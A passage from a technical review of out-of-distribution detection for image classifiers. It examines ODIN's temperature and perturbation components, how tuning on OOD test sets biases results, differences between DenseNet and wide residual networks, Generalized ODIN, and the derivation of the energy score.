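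The perturbation therefore helps only if familiar images have larger gradients than OOD images. Liang and colleagues found that, on the DenseNet, the gradient tended to have a larger L1 norm for CIFAR-10 images than for most OOD images. More importantly, the difference also appeared between images with the same softmax score, so the gradient adds information that the score lacks. They saw this at both T = 1 and T = 1000.

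In *Learning ODIN*, Jevnisek and Avidan (2022) reproduced both the larger gradients and the larger average logit gap on CIFAR-10. They then added a term to the training objective that encourages a large gradient for the correct class relative to the others. With a ResNet-18, ODIN's average AUROC over ten OOD sets rose from 89.1% to 93.6% and its FPR95 fell from 27.8% to 25.1%, while classification accuracy dropped by one point. This fits the explanation, but the new training also widened the logit gaps of familiar images, so the improvement can't be attributed to the gradient alone. On a ResNet-34, FPR95 fell by almost 8 points but AUROC barely changed.

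The first-order formula fails when ε is too large. In a ReLU network, a small step that stays inside one affine region changes D by exactly the amount in the formula. A larger step crosses into regions with other slopes, where the original gradient no longer describes how D changes. Liang and colleagues saw detection get worse at large ε and attributed this to the higher-order terms of the expansion.

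### Temperature or perturbation?

Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the two components separately on a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN's 26,032 house numbers as the OOD images. They averaged three training runs:

| Score | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.939 | 0.919 |
| Temperature only | 0.951 | 0.920 |
| Perturbation only | 0.968 | 0.948 |
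| Both | 0.964 | 0.939 |

The perturbation accounts for most of the gain, and adding temperature scaling to it brought no further benefit. The full method did slightly worse than the perturbation alone, but the difference is too small to mean much with three runs.

Their version also differs from the original because they computed the gradient at the training temperature of 1 and applied T = 1000 only in the second forward pass. The gradient of log S is proportional to the gradient of the top logit minus the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. These weights are nearly equal at T = 1000 but fall mostly on the top class and the next most probable classes at T = 1, so some pixels may move in opposite directions at the two temperatures.

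Berger and colleagues also tested networks that distinguish two conditions on chest X-rays, with X-rays of other conditions as the OOD images. In their first setting, AUROC was 0.678 with MSP, also 0.678 with temperature alone, and 0.841 with the perturbation. Temperature could not have helped there, because with two classes the score rises with the gap between the two logits at every T, so the ranking never changes. Berger and colleagues still see a practical use for it. After the perturbation, nearly all scores at T = 1 were close to 100%, which makes it hard to choose a threshold, and T = 5 spread them out again.

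Temperature plays a larger role in Liang and colleagues' own results. Their OOD sets included photographs from TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and from LSUN, a collection of scenes, each either cropped or shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Tuning ODIN on cropped LSUN images gave T = 1000 and ε = 0, which is temperature scaling alone. On shrunken TinyImageNet images, this setting lowered the DenseNet's FPR95 from 40.7% to 14.9%, and a perturbation of 0.0014 lowered it further to 7.5%. On WRN-28-10, FPR95 fell from 45.6% to 32.9% with temperature alone and to 25.5% with the best perturbation. In both cases, temperature accounted for more than half of the improvement.

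The OOD set probably explains part of the disagreement. In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), the perturbation improved detection when the OOD images came from SVHN, but no ε above zero helped with LSUN, TinyImageNet or STL-10, another set of object photographs. Berger and colleagues' choice of SVHN may therefore have favored the perturbation. In the 2022 experiments, a larger ε also made ODIN worse at detecting the network's own errors on familiar images, even with SVHN as the OOD set. ε = 0 worked best for rejecting both wrong labels and OOD images.

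### Tuning on the test sets

ODIN has two settings to choose before anyone can set its threshold. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD test set and searched 10 temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 evenly spaced values of ε from 0 to 0.004. For each OOD set, they kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on the held-out images and evaluated it on the rest. On CIFAR-10 the search chose T = 1000 for all three networks and every OOD set. The best ε varied:

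| OOD set | DenseNet-BC | WRN-28-10 | WRN-40-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.0014 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 0.0014 | 0.0011 | 0.0008 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 0.0014 | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
| iSUN (scenes), shrunk | 0.0014 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Uniform noise | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 |

Liang and colleagues describe a grid with steps of 0.0002, but they must have searched more finely for WRN-28-10, because two of its values, 0.0005 and 0.0011, aren't on that grid.

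This procedure keeps the tuning images out of the evaluation, but the tuning and evaluation images come from the same collection. The detector is therefore tuned for the kind of OOD image it will be tested on, which an operator normally can't know in advance. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, objected to such experiments mainly because the outliers available for tuning may differ from those a system meets in use. They proposed a test with three datasets: a familiar one, an OOD set for tuning and a different OOD set for evaluation. ODIN did fairly well on this stricter test. According to Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, it beat several popular alternatives, including averages over several independently trained networks, in the resulting comparison of 15 methods.

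In an appendix, Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on one OOD set, tested it on the others, and concluded that the choice of tuning set "appears to be unimportant". This is nearly true for the DenseNet, because six of the seven sets led to the same settings. Tuning on the seventh, cropped LSUN, turned the perturbation off, which roughly doubled FPR95 on the shrunken photographs.

The WRN-28-10 results are less reassuring. On cropped LSUN, FPR95 was 35.0% with MSP and 21.8% with ODIN tuned on the same kind of image. When the tuning images came from another set, ODIN's FPR95 was between 28.1% and 31.3%, so it lost between about half and three quarters of its advantage. The appendix supports the conclusion that ODIN never did worse than MSP in any of these pairings. The test was mild, though, because most of the tuning sets were everyday photographs from similar sources, processed in the same two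 ways.

Later experiments also showed that the choice of tuning set affects detection performance. In *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), ODIN's AUROC on a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-100 varied noticeably with the OOD set used for tuning. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), Mondal, Xie and colleagues tuned several recent detectors on different OOD sets, using a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18. The choice of set changed FPR95 enough to change which detector performed best. A published ranking of tuned detectors may therefore partly reflect the images used for tuning.

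### Choosing the perturbation from familiar images alone

*Generalized ODIN* removes the need for OOD images. Hsu and colleagues fix T at 1000, because its effect has leveled off by then, and choose the ε that gives familiar validation images the highest total score:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in V} S(\tilde{x};T)$$

Here V is the set of validation images. The search covers only six values of ε, from 0.0025 to 0.08, each about double the one before. Hsu and colleagues argue that if familiar images gain more from the perturbation than OOD images do, an ε that gives familiar images a large gain should also separate the two groups.

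The argument has a gap because, in the first-order formula, every image's score rises steadily with ε, so the total has no maximum. The total can peak only where the approximation is no longer accurate, and the criterion doesn't measure how much the OOD images' scores have risen by that point. The grid also excludes zero, which was the best value for cropped LSUN. If Hsu and colleagues measure ε in the same unit as Liang and colleagues, even their smallest value exceeds every setting in the table above.

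The results on CIFAR-10 were mostly poor. On a DenseNet, ODIN with this choice of ε had a lower average AUROC than MSP on five of eight OOD sets, including all four TinyImageNet and LSUN sets. FPR95 was better than MSP's on seven of the eight. It fell by about 40 points on the two kinds of random noise, but by only 3 to 12 points on the five photographic sets where it improved, which left it far from the figures for ODIN tuned on OOD images:

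| FPR95, CIFAR-10, DenseNet | MSP | ODIN, ε from familiar images | ODIN, tuned on the OOD set | DeConf-C (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 52.6% | 48.1% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 43.7% | 40.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| SVHN | 59.5% | 51.3% | 13.8% | 6.0% |

Hsu and colleagues copied the figures for tuned ODIN from an earlier paper, which used a different trained copy of the DenseNet, so tuning may not account for the whole difference. Chance in training clearly mattered, since FPR95 for ODIN with ε chosen from familiar images had a standard deviation of 16 to 18 points across three runs on the two shrunken sets. Still, Liang and colleagues' DenseNet had reached an FPR95 of 14.9% on shrunken TinyImageNet images with no perturbation, which suggests that a badly chosen ε can be worse than none. The method did worse again on a ResNet-34, with an AUROC of 63.9% on SVHN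 against 87.7% for MSP. It did much better with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, raising the DenseNet's AUROC on all eight OOD sets.

The last column of the table belongs to a second proposal in the same paper. Hsu and colleagues note that a classifier's probabilities take for granted that the picture is familiar. By the rule for conditional probability,

$$p(\text{class} \mid \text{familiar}, x) = \frac{p(\text{class and familiar} \mid x)}{p(\text{familiar} \mid x)}$$

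A classifier's confidence in a class can be written as the probability that an image is in-distribution and belongs to that class, divided by the probability that it is in-distribution. For an OOD image, these might be 0.09 and 0.1, which gives a misleading confidence of 90%. Generalized ODIN imitates this division with a classifier whose logits are quotients, z_i = h_i(x)/g(x). A small extra layer computes g(x) from the feature vector, so g(x) acts as a temperature that the network learns to set for each image. The detector ignores g(x) and uses the largest h_i(x) as its score. In the version called DeConf-C, h_i(x) is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector of class i.

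DeConf-C needs no OOD images and matched or beat tuned ODIN in these tests, but it isn't a post-hoc score because it requires training a new network. CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed about the same, at 95.0% compared with 95.2%. The perturbation made little difference to DeConf-C on a ResNet-34, where its AUROC averaged 97.3% over the six photographic OOD sets without the perturbation and 97.1% with it, compared with 89.8% for MSP.

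*Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) also objects that Hsu and colleagues used the same CIFAR images to choose ε and to represent familiar inputs in the final test, which may have inflated their results. It proposes taking the tuning images out of the training set instead, which would reduce accuracy somewhat. Choosing one setting from six candidate values could cause little overfitting, and correcting for it would only make ODIN's disappointing CIFAR-10 figures worse.

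Hsu and colleagues also tested what kind of unfamiliarity the perturbed score detects. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 kinds of object from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes in several styles. For photographs of new classes, AUROC was 75.1% with MSP and 69.9% with ODIN. For quick line drawings of the classes the network was trained on, it was 78.8% with MSP and 96.4% with ODIN. ODIN's advantage in this test came from sensitivity to style, but rejecting those drawings is a mistake under the class-based definition of OOD.

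Mondal and colleagues propose a different substitute for OOD images. They leave a few classes out of the training data, train a new network on the rest and treat the missing classes as the OOD set. They repeat this with different random choices of classes, then take the detector settings that work best on average and apply them to the original network. The procedure requires many extra training runs. For detectors with many parameters, it consistently beat tuning on noise or on adversarial images, but for detectors with few parameters, all the approaches did about equally well. ODIN has only two parameters, so the extra training may not be worthwhile. Some researchers skip tuning. The experiments in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* used T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014, because choosing ε in the original way would have required labeled OOD images.

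## ODIN on DenseNet and on wide residual networks

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on CIFAR-10 with one DenseNet-BC, one WRN-28-10 and one WRN-40-4. ODIN beat MSP on all three, but the margins varied widely. When the OOD images were patches cut from TinyImageNet images, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on the DenseNet but only from 38.9% to 23.4% on WRN-28-10. The DenseNet figure became the method's headline result, appearing in the paper's abstract and at the top of the released code, *ODIN*. Later experiments reproduced gains of that size on some image sets but not on others, and in a 2020 comparison the results were mostly better on the wide network.

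### The 2018 results

Each cell below gives the result for MSP and then for ODIN, tuned separately for each OOD set.

| OOD set | DenseNet-BC, FPR95 (%) | WRN-28-10, FPR95 (%) | WRN-40-4, FPR95 (%) | DenseNet-BC, AUROC (%) | WRN-28-10, AUROC (%) | WRN-40-4, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 → 4.3 | 38.9 → 23.4 | 49.8 → 36.7 | 95.3 → 99.1 | 92.9 → 94.2 | 87.3 → 89.3 |
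| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.8 → 7.5 | 45.6 → 25.5 | 62.3 → 49.1 | 94.1 → 98.5 | 91.0 → 92.1 | 79.3 → 81.6 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 → 8.7 | 35.0 → 21.8 | 34.6 → 23.0 | 94.8 → 98.2 | 94.5 → 95.9 | 93.4 → 95.1 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6 → 3.8 | 35.0 → 17.6 | 54.5 → 35.1 | 95.4 → 99.2 | 93.9 → 95.4 | 84.7 → 87.0 |
| iSUN, shrunk | 37.2 → 6.3 | 40.6 → 21.3 | 58.6 → 41.0 | 94.8 → 98.8 | 92.5 → 93.7 | 82.1 → 84.9 |
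| Uniform noise | 23.5 → 0.0 | 1.6 → 0.0 | 26.6 → 3.2 | 96.5 → 99.9 | 99.2 → 100.0 | 96.1 → 99.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 21.8 → 0.9 | 97.5 → 100.0 | 99.5 → 100.0 | 96.5 → 99.7 |

With MSP, the DenseNet and WRN-28-10 have similar FPR95, averaging 37.1% and 39.0% over the five photographic sets, and the wide network does better on cropped LSUN. With ODIN, the averages fall to 6.1% and 21.9%. The gap grows from 2 points to 16, so nearly all of it comes from ODIN helping the DenseNet more. WRN-40-4, by contrast, is already 15 points behind the DenseNet with MSP. ODIN lowers its average from 52.0% to 37.0%, which leaves it 31 points behind.

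Neither accuracy nor size explains this order, since ODIN helped least on WRN-40-4, which is in the middle on both. The DenseNet had the highest test error, at 4.81%, compared with 4.3% for WRN-40-4 and 3.71% for WRN-28-10. The DenseNet is also the smallest network, and WRN-28-10 is the largest.

ODIN's advantage over MSP on WRN-28-10 looks smaller in AUROC, which rises by only 1.1 to 1.5 points on the photographic sets, while FPR95 falls by 13 to 20 points. AUPR-In, which treats familiar images as positive, falls slightly on two sets, from 89.7% to 89.0% on shrunk TinyImageNet and from 91.7% to 91.2% on iSUN. Since the mix of images is the same for both scores, AUPR-In can fall only if ODIN does worse than MSP at some thresholds. These are probably stricter than the 95% threshold, where ODIN is far ahead. An operator willing to reject many familiar images might therefore do better with MSP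 on this network. The abstract of the ODIN paper claims a large, consistent advantage over MSP without qualification, but the discussion of the main results ties the claim to FPR95 and detection error, which both describe the 95% threshold.

### Do gradients explain the gap?

ODIN's perturbation helps when familiar images have larger gradients than OOD images, so the DenseNet might simply have more informative gradients. Liang and colleagues plotted the size of the gradient at each softmax score for all three networks, along with the effects of T and ε, but did not discuss how the networks differ. Their results with the settings tuned on cropped LSUN, which leave the perturbation out, allow a more direct test:

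| Average FPR95, five photographic sets | DenseNet-BC | WRN-28-10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.1% | 39.0% | 2 points |
| Temperature only | 10.5% | 27.3% | 17 points |
| Full ODIN | 6.1% | 21.9% | 16 points |

The whole gap between the DenseNet and WRN-28-10 is present before ODIN perturbs the input, so the gradients used for the perturbation did not create it. The perturbation then lowers the average by about 4 points on the DenseNet and 5 on WRN-28-10. That removes about two fifths of the remaining errors on the DenseNet and one fifth on WRN-28-10, so the gradients may still be somewhat more useful on the DenseNet.

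This can be seen on cropped LSUN alone, because ODIN used no perturbation there on any of the three networks. The DenseNet has the highest FPR95 of the three without ODIN, 39.3%, and the lowest with it, 8.7%.

The difference must therefore lie mainly in the logits. At T = 1000, the score ranks images by how far the top logit is above the mean logit, while MSP depends mostly on the classes with logits closest to the top one. Switching from MSP to this score helps far more on the DenseNet than on the wide residual network. Liang and colleagues explain why a high temperature can help, but not why it helps one network so much more than another.

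Liang and colleagues also trained the two architectures differently. They trained the DenseNet for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) in batches of 64, and the wide networks for 200 epochs in batches of 128, which gave the DenseNet about 235,000 weight updates and the wide networks about 78,000. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so tends to keep the logits smaller, probably differed too. Hsu and colleagues, who used the same numbers of epochs and batch sizes as Liang and colleagues for these architectures, set it to 0.0001 for the DenseNet and 0.0005 for WRN-28-10. We therefore can't tell from the 2018 results how much of the difference between the networks is due to architecture and how much to training.

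### The same architectures with more classes

Liang and colleagues also trained all three architectures on CIFAR-100, which offers a partial check on whether the DenseNet's advantage was luck. With MSP, the DenseNet and WRN-28-10 were again within a point of each other, averaging 77.5% and 76.9% FPR95 on the five photographic sets. ODIN lowered these averages to 34.5% and 50.6%, so the DenseNet again gained much more.

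In a further experiment, they trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as an additional OOD set. They measured how far each OOD set was from the training classes with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical distance between two collections of images. The DenseNet's advantage was large only on the most distant sets:

| OOD set | MMD from the 80 classes | DenseNet-BC, ODIN FPR95 | WRN-28-10, ODIN FPR95 |
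|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 0.43 | 20.9% | 45.5% |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.40 | 22.7% | 46.7% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 0.120 | 45.9% | 49.0% |
| iSUN, shrunk | 0.116 | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 0.095 | 46.3% | 48.8% |
| The other 20 classes | 0.057 | 81.1% | 78.3% |

On the 20 held-out classes, the wide network was slightly ahead, and ODIN improved on MSP by only 2 to 3 points on either network. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, however, the DenseNet led by 13 to 19 points on both cropped and shrunk photographs. With CIFAR-100 as a near-OOD set, ODIN lowered this DenseNet's FPR95 from 57.1% to 47.2%, a drop about a third as large as its average on the photographic sets. Liang and colleagues give no wide-network result for this pair of datasets.

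### A 2020 test with the opposite result

Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, tested six detectors on CIFAR-10. Their main network was a WRN-28-10, and they repeated the tests on a DenseNet-100 to see whether the architecture mattered. Each OOD set had 1,000 images, scaled to the size of CIFAR-10 images. The sets included MNIST (handwritten digits), VOC12 (photographs of objects) and a new collection of internet photographs that earlier evaluations of detectors had not used. These are ODIN's results on unmodified images:

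| OOD set | DenseNet-100, FPR95 | WRN-28-10, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 29.2% | 24.7% |
| VOC12 | 24.9% | 17.8% |
| Internet photographs | 41.5% | 30.3% |
| MNIST | 6.0% | 28.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 9.9% | 13.3% |
| Uniform noise | 53.3% | 12.1% |

ODIN did worse on the DenseNet for all three photographic sets and for uniform noise, but better for Gaussian noise and much better for digits. Song and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture can sharply reduce detection performance, and recommend testing every detector on several networks.

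They did not test MSP, so their figures show how well ODIN did on each network but not how much it improved on MSP. Their DenseNet may have been poorly suited to detection in general. On ImageNet and VOC12, the three other detectors that depend on the classifier also did worse with the DenseNet, though two of them require retraining and so did not use the same weights as ODIN.

### Later tests of the DenseNet result

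*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports DenseNet results on shrunk TinyImageNet and shrunk LSUN that match the original ones to within half a point (see the table below). The paper's code page, *deep Mahalanobis detector*, lists the CIFAR-10 DenseNet as a download from the ODIN project, and the two OOD sets came from there too. The close match therefore shows that the published procedure works on the original network, but it isn't an independent replication.

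Other papers relied on the same network. Hsu and colleagues copied their figures for tuned ODIN from Lee and colleagues, and the Vector Institute's *gram ood detection* code also uses the released DenseNets. Several published tables therefore repeat essentially one measurement. Convenience may have been one reason for using the DenseNet, since the original code needed one GPU for it and three for the wide network.

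Lee and colleagues did train their own ResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network of ordinary width. They tuned ODIN in two ways, on images from the OOD set and on adversarial examples made from familiar images:

| OOD set | Network | MSP, FPR95 | ODIN, tuned on OOD images | ODIN, tuned on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | DenseNet | 41.1% | 7.6% | 12.9% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | ResNet-34 | 55.3% | 27.5% | 30.4% |
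| LSUN, shrunk | DenseNet | 33.4% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| LSUN, shrunk | ResNet-34 | 54.6% | 26.2% | 30.0% |
| SVHN | DenseNet | 59.8% | 13.8% | 29.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-34 | 67.5% | 13.4% | 59.7% |

On the shrunk photographs, the DenseNet stayed about 20 points ahead under either kind of tuning. On images of house numbers, the two networks scored the same when Lee and colleagues tuned on house numbers, but differed by 30 points when they did not. The tuning method can therefore determine whether one architecture appears better than another.

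*DICE* provides stronger evidence for the large DenseNet gain, because it reports ODIN on a separately trained network with a shorter schedule of 100 epochs. It used T = 1000 and ε = 0.004 for all OOD sets. Yixuan Li co-wrote both *DICE* and the original ODIN paper, so the research teams overlap.

| OOD set | MSP, FPR95 | ODIN, FPR95 | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, shrunk | 42.1% | 3.1% | +4.5 points |
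| iSUN | 42.3% | 4.0% | +4.4 points |
| LSUN, cropped | 33.6% | 4.7% | +3.3 points |
| SVHN | 47.2% | 25.3% | +1.1 points |
| Places365 | 63.0% | 52.9% | no change |
| Textures | 64.2% | 57.5% | −5.8 points |

The results on LSUN and iSUN match those from 2018, so the large gain on these sets didn't depend on the original network or on separate tuning for each set. But the gain is only 10 points on Places365 and 7 on Textures. Places365 contains scene photographs, like LSUN and iSUN, yet ODIN's FPR95 is more than ten times as high on it. The scenes themselves probably don't explain such a large difference, which suggests that it comes from how the images were prepared.

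Hsu and colleagues trained three new DenseNets for as long as the original. They were equally accurate but gained much less from ODIN. Choosing ε from familiar images can't fully explain this, because the new networks were also worse with MSP, which has nothing to tune. Their average FPR95 with MSP on the five photographic sets was 48.4%, compared with 37.1% for the original. The original was therefore unusually good at detection for a DenseNet, even before ODIN. The new DenseNets also had no clear advantage over a residual network. With ODIN, a ResNet-34 had a lower FPR95 on four of the five sets. On shrunk LSUN, for example, its FPR95 was 31.9%, compared with 40.8% for the DenseNets.

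*Joint Distribution across Representation Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that a variant of ODIN made detection worse. On a DenseNet, FPR95 rose from 18.8% with MSP to 28.9% on TinyImageNet and from 16.7% to 22.3% on iSUN. The paper labels the variant "ODIN*", Hsu and colleagues' name for the version that chooses ε from familiar images, so these results probably don't test the original tuning. The MSP figure on TinyImageNet is less than half the 2018 figure, another sign that the baseline varies widely between copies of a DenseNet.

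For wide networks, the *ODIN* example in the PyTorch-OOD library repeats the benchmark on a different wide residual network with ε fixed at 0.002. AUROC rose by 1.6 to 3.2 points on the four photographic sets it covers. These gains are somewhat larger than those on the original WRN-28-10 and smaller than those on the original DenseNet. (The library appears to use the reversed definition of FPR95, so those figures aren't comparable.)

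### Why the 2018 and 2020 results disagree

The smaller samples in the 2020 test are not enough to explain the reversal. With 1,000 OOD images, an FPR95 near 27% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The 4.5-point difference on ImageNet is therefore only moderately reliable, but the 11-point difference on internet photographs is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

Separate tuning for each OOD set doesn't explain the DenseNet's lead in 2018. When Liang and colleagues tuned on one set and tested on another, the DenseNet's worst result on each photographic set still beat WRN-28-10's best. On iSUN, for example, the DenseNet's worst was 12.6% and WRN-28-10's best was 21.3%. Tuning could still have hurt the DenseNet in 2020. Hsu and colleagues' results show how badly ODIN can do with a different ε, and Song and colleagues do not report T or ε.

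They also leave out the test error, the training schedule and whether their DenseNet-100 has the bottlenecks and compression of the original. Their DenseNet accepted 53.3% of uniform noise, while the 2018 DenseNet accepted at most 4.5% of either kind of noise, even without the perturbation. The results on photographs differ mostly for the DenseNet, whose FPR95 was 29.2% on ImageNet, compared with 7.5% on shrunk TinyImageNet in 2018. For the WRN-28-10, the corresponding figures were 24.7% and 25.5%.

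The choice of images is the best-supported explanation for that difference. In *DICE*, the same DenseNet and ODIN setting had an FPR95 of 3.1% on one collection of scenes and 52.9% on another, a wider range than the DenseNet had on photographs across the two tests. If the 2018 image sets are unusually easy for ODIN on a DenseNet, the architecture's lead could disappear on other photographs even if both experiments were sound. Differences between trained copies probably contributed too, but their share is unknown because each test used only one network per architecture.

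## How the energy score works

ODIN's results depend on how its perturbation is tuned, while the energy score requires no tuning and no change to the picture. It is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits:

$$S_E(x) = \log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score as a direct replacement for MSP. Both scores take one forward pass. The energy score is 6.002 for the earlier logit vector A = (6, 0, −6) and 4.005 for B = (4, −2, −2). It is highest, at 6.127, for C = (6, 4, −10), which comes from a familiar image that MSP ranks below the OOD image B.

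### From the Gibbs distribution to a score

An energy-based model assigns a number, the energy E(x, y), to each combination of a picture x and a label y. Lower energy means a better match. The Gibbs distribution, which comes from statistical physics, turns these energies into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/T}}{\sum_{y'} e^{-E(x,y')/T}}$$

Liu and colleagues define the energy of a label as its negative logit, E(x, y) = −z_y. The formula then becomes the softmax at temperature T, so any softmax classifier is also an energy-based model. In physics, the denominator is the partition function, and −T times its logarithm is the Helmholtz free energy:

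$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i/T}$$

The energy score is −E(x), usually at T = 1. The minus sign makes familiar images score higher, because they should have low energy.

### Why training lowers the energy of familiar images

For a training image with correct label y, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}$$

The last term is the energy score itself, so minimizing that term alone would lower the score. Minimizing the first term raises the correct logit and therefore the score. Liu and colleagues argue that the correct class usually dominates the sum, so the score rises overall.

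A short calculation shows when this holds. The derivative of the loss is p_y − 1 for the correct logit and p_i for every other logit. A small gradient step of size η therefore raises the correct logit by η(1 − p_y) and lowers each of the others by ηp_i. Since the energy score changes by p_i for each unit of change in logit i, the step changes it by

$$\eta\left(p_y - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i^2\right)$$

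With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.54. The bracket is 0.16 if the first class is correct, so the score rises, and −0.34 if the second class is correct, so the score falls. The sum of squares can never exceed the largest probability, so the score never falls when the network already ranks the correct class first, as an accurate network does for most training images. The calculation assumes that each image's logits can change independently, whereas in a real network an update for one image also affects the others.

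This loss does not use OOD images. They get lower scores only if the network happens to respond to them more weakly, as Pearce and colleagues' account of missing features predicts. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found such a difference in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. When they projected the feature vectors into two dimensions, those of familiar images were longer than those of texture photographs. The energy score is sensitive to this length. Halving A's feature vector roughly halves the energy score, from 6.002 to 3.051, whereas it lowered MSP by less than 5 points in the earlier example.

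### What MSP loses

Taking the logarithm of MSP gives an identity that connects the two scores:

$$\log \text{MSP}(x) = z_{\max} - S_E(x)$$

Here z_max is the largest logit. Liu and colleagues write the right-hand side as the free energy plus the maximum logit, which is equivalent because S_E = −E. For A, the difference is 6 − 6.0025 = −0.0025, and e^(−0.0025) is 0.9975, which matches A's maximum softmax probability.

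Both quantities on the right of the identity tend to be higher for familiar images. MSP subtracts one from the other and so cancels most of the information they share, which is why Liu and colleagues call it a biased score. They give the example of a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number scored by a wide residual network. MSP was 1.0 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. By the identity, the largest logits must have been about 11.19 and 7.10, so the gap in energy scores comes almost entirely from the largest logit. This is a single chosen pair, and at the usual threshold the energy score still accepted about 36% of house numbers on that network.

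The maximum logit, z_max, can also serve as a score. Rearranging the identity gives S_E = z_max − log MSP, so the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by between 0 and log K, which is 2.30 for ten classes. At an MSP of 99%, the excess is only 0.01. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the energy score as a smooth approximation of the maximum logit.

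The three scores differ in how they treat the logits other than the largest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) writes them as variants of one formula. High values among these other logits raise the energy score, lower MSP and leave the maximum logit unchanged. The earlier picture with two known objects has logits (6, 6, −6), so its maximum logit is 6 and its energy score is 6.69. A threshold of 5 on either score accepts this picture and rejects B, which no MSP threshold can do. Logit-based scores did much worse on the real ambiguous images that Li and colleagues tested.

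### Why high temperature helps ODIN but hurts energy

ODIN works best at a temperature of about 1000, so Liu and colleagues tried raising the temperature for the energy score too. FPR95 on their wide residual network got worse as T rose from 1 to 1000, and they recommend T = 1. They attribute this to high temperatures making the energy scores of familiar and OOD images harder to distinguish. The order of the scores must also change, because smaller differences alone can't explain the decline. ODIN's scores also move closer together at high temperature, but they still rank images well.

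The derivatives in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), a paper on temperature scaling, show how. Let β = 1/T. The first derivative of log Σ e^(βz_i) with respect to β is the average logit, weighted by the class probabilities at that temperature. The second derivative is the variance of the logits under the same weights. At β = 0, which corresponds to an infinite temperature, every class has the same weight. The derivatives are then the ordinary mean z̄ and variance v of the logits. A Taylor expansion around that point, multiplied by T, gives

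$$S_E(x;T) = T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i/T} \approx T \log K + \bar z + \frac{v}{2T}$$

The term T log K is the same for every image and the variance term shrinks as T grows, so the ranking of images approaches a ranking by mean logit.

ODIN's score without the perturbation, S(x;T), obeys the same identity as MSP at every temperature:

$$T \log S(x;T) = z_{\max} - S_E(x;T)$$

The log of ODIN's softmax score, multiplied by T, equals the top logit minus the energy score. At T = 1, the energy score is almost equal to the top logit. At T = 1000, it is about the mean logit plus a constant. If the mean logit carries little information, the energy score is therefore almost useless at high temperature, while ODIN still retains the useful top logit.

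### Why the mean logit carries little information

The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits are the class probabilities, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the derivatives add up to zero. A gradient step on the logits raises the correct class's logit and lowers the others by the same total, so the mean logit doesn't change.

The same holds for the weights of the last layer. Since z = Wh + b, the gradient for the weights of class i is the feature vector h times the derivative of the loss with respect to logit i. These gradients sum to zero over the classes for every image, so the loss never changes the sum of the class weight vectors. By the same argument, it never changes the sum of the constants b. Both sums keep their random starting values unless something else changes them.

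Weight decay does change them, because it shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derived the result for training time t and weight decay λ:

$$\text{sum}(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\,\text{sum}(0)$$

The formula doesn't depend on the training images. Kunin and colleagues checked it by training VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet for 100 epochs. The measured sums followed the predicted curves almost exactly. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, mainly speeds up the decay at its usual setting.

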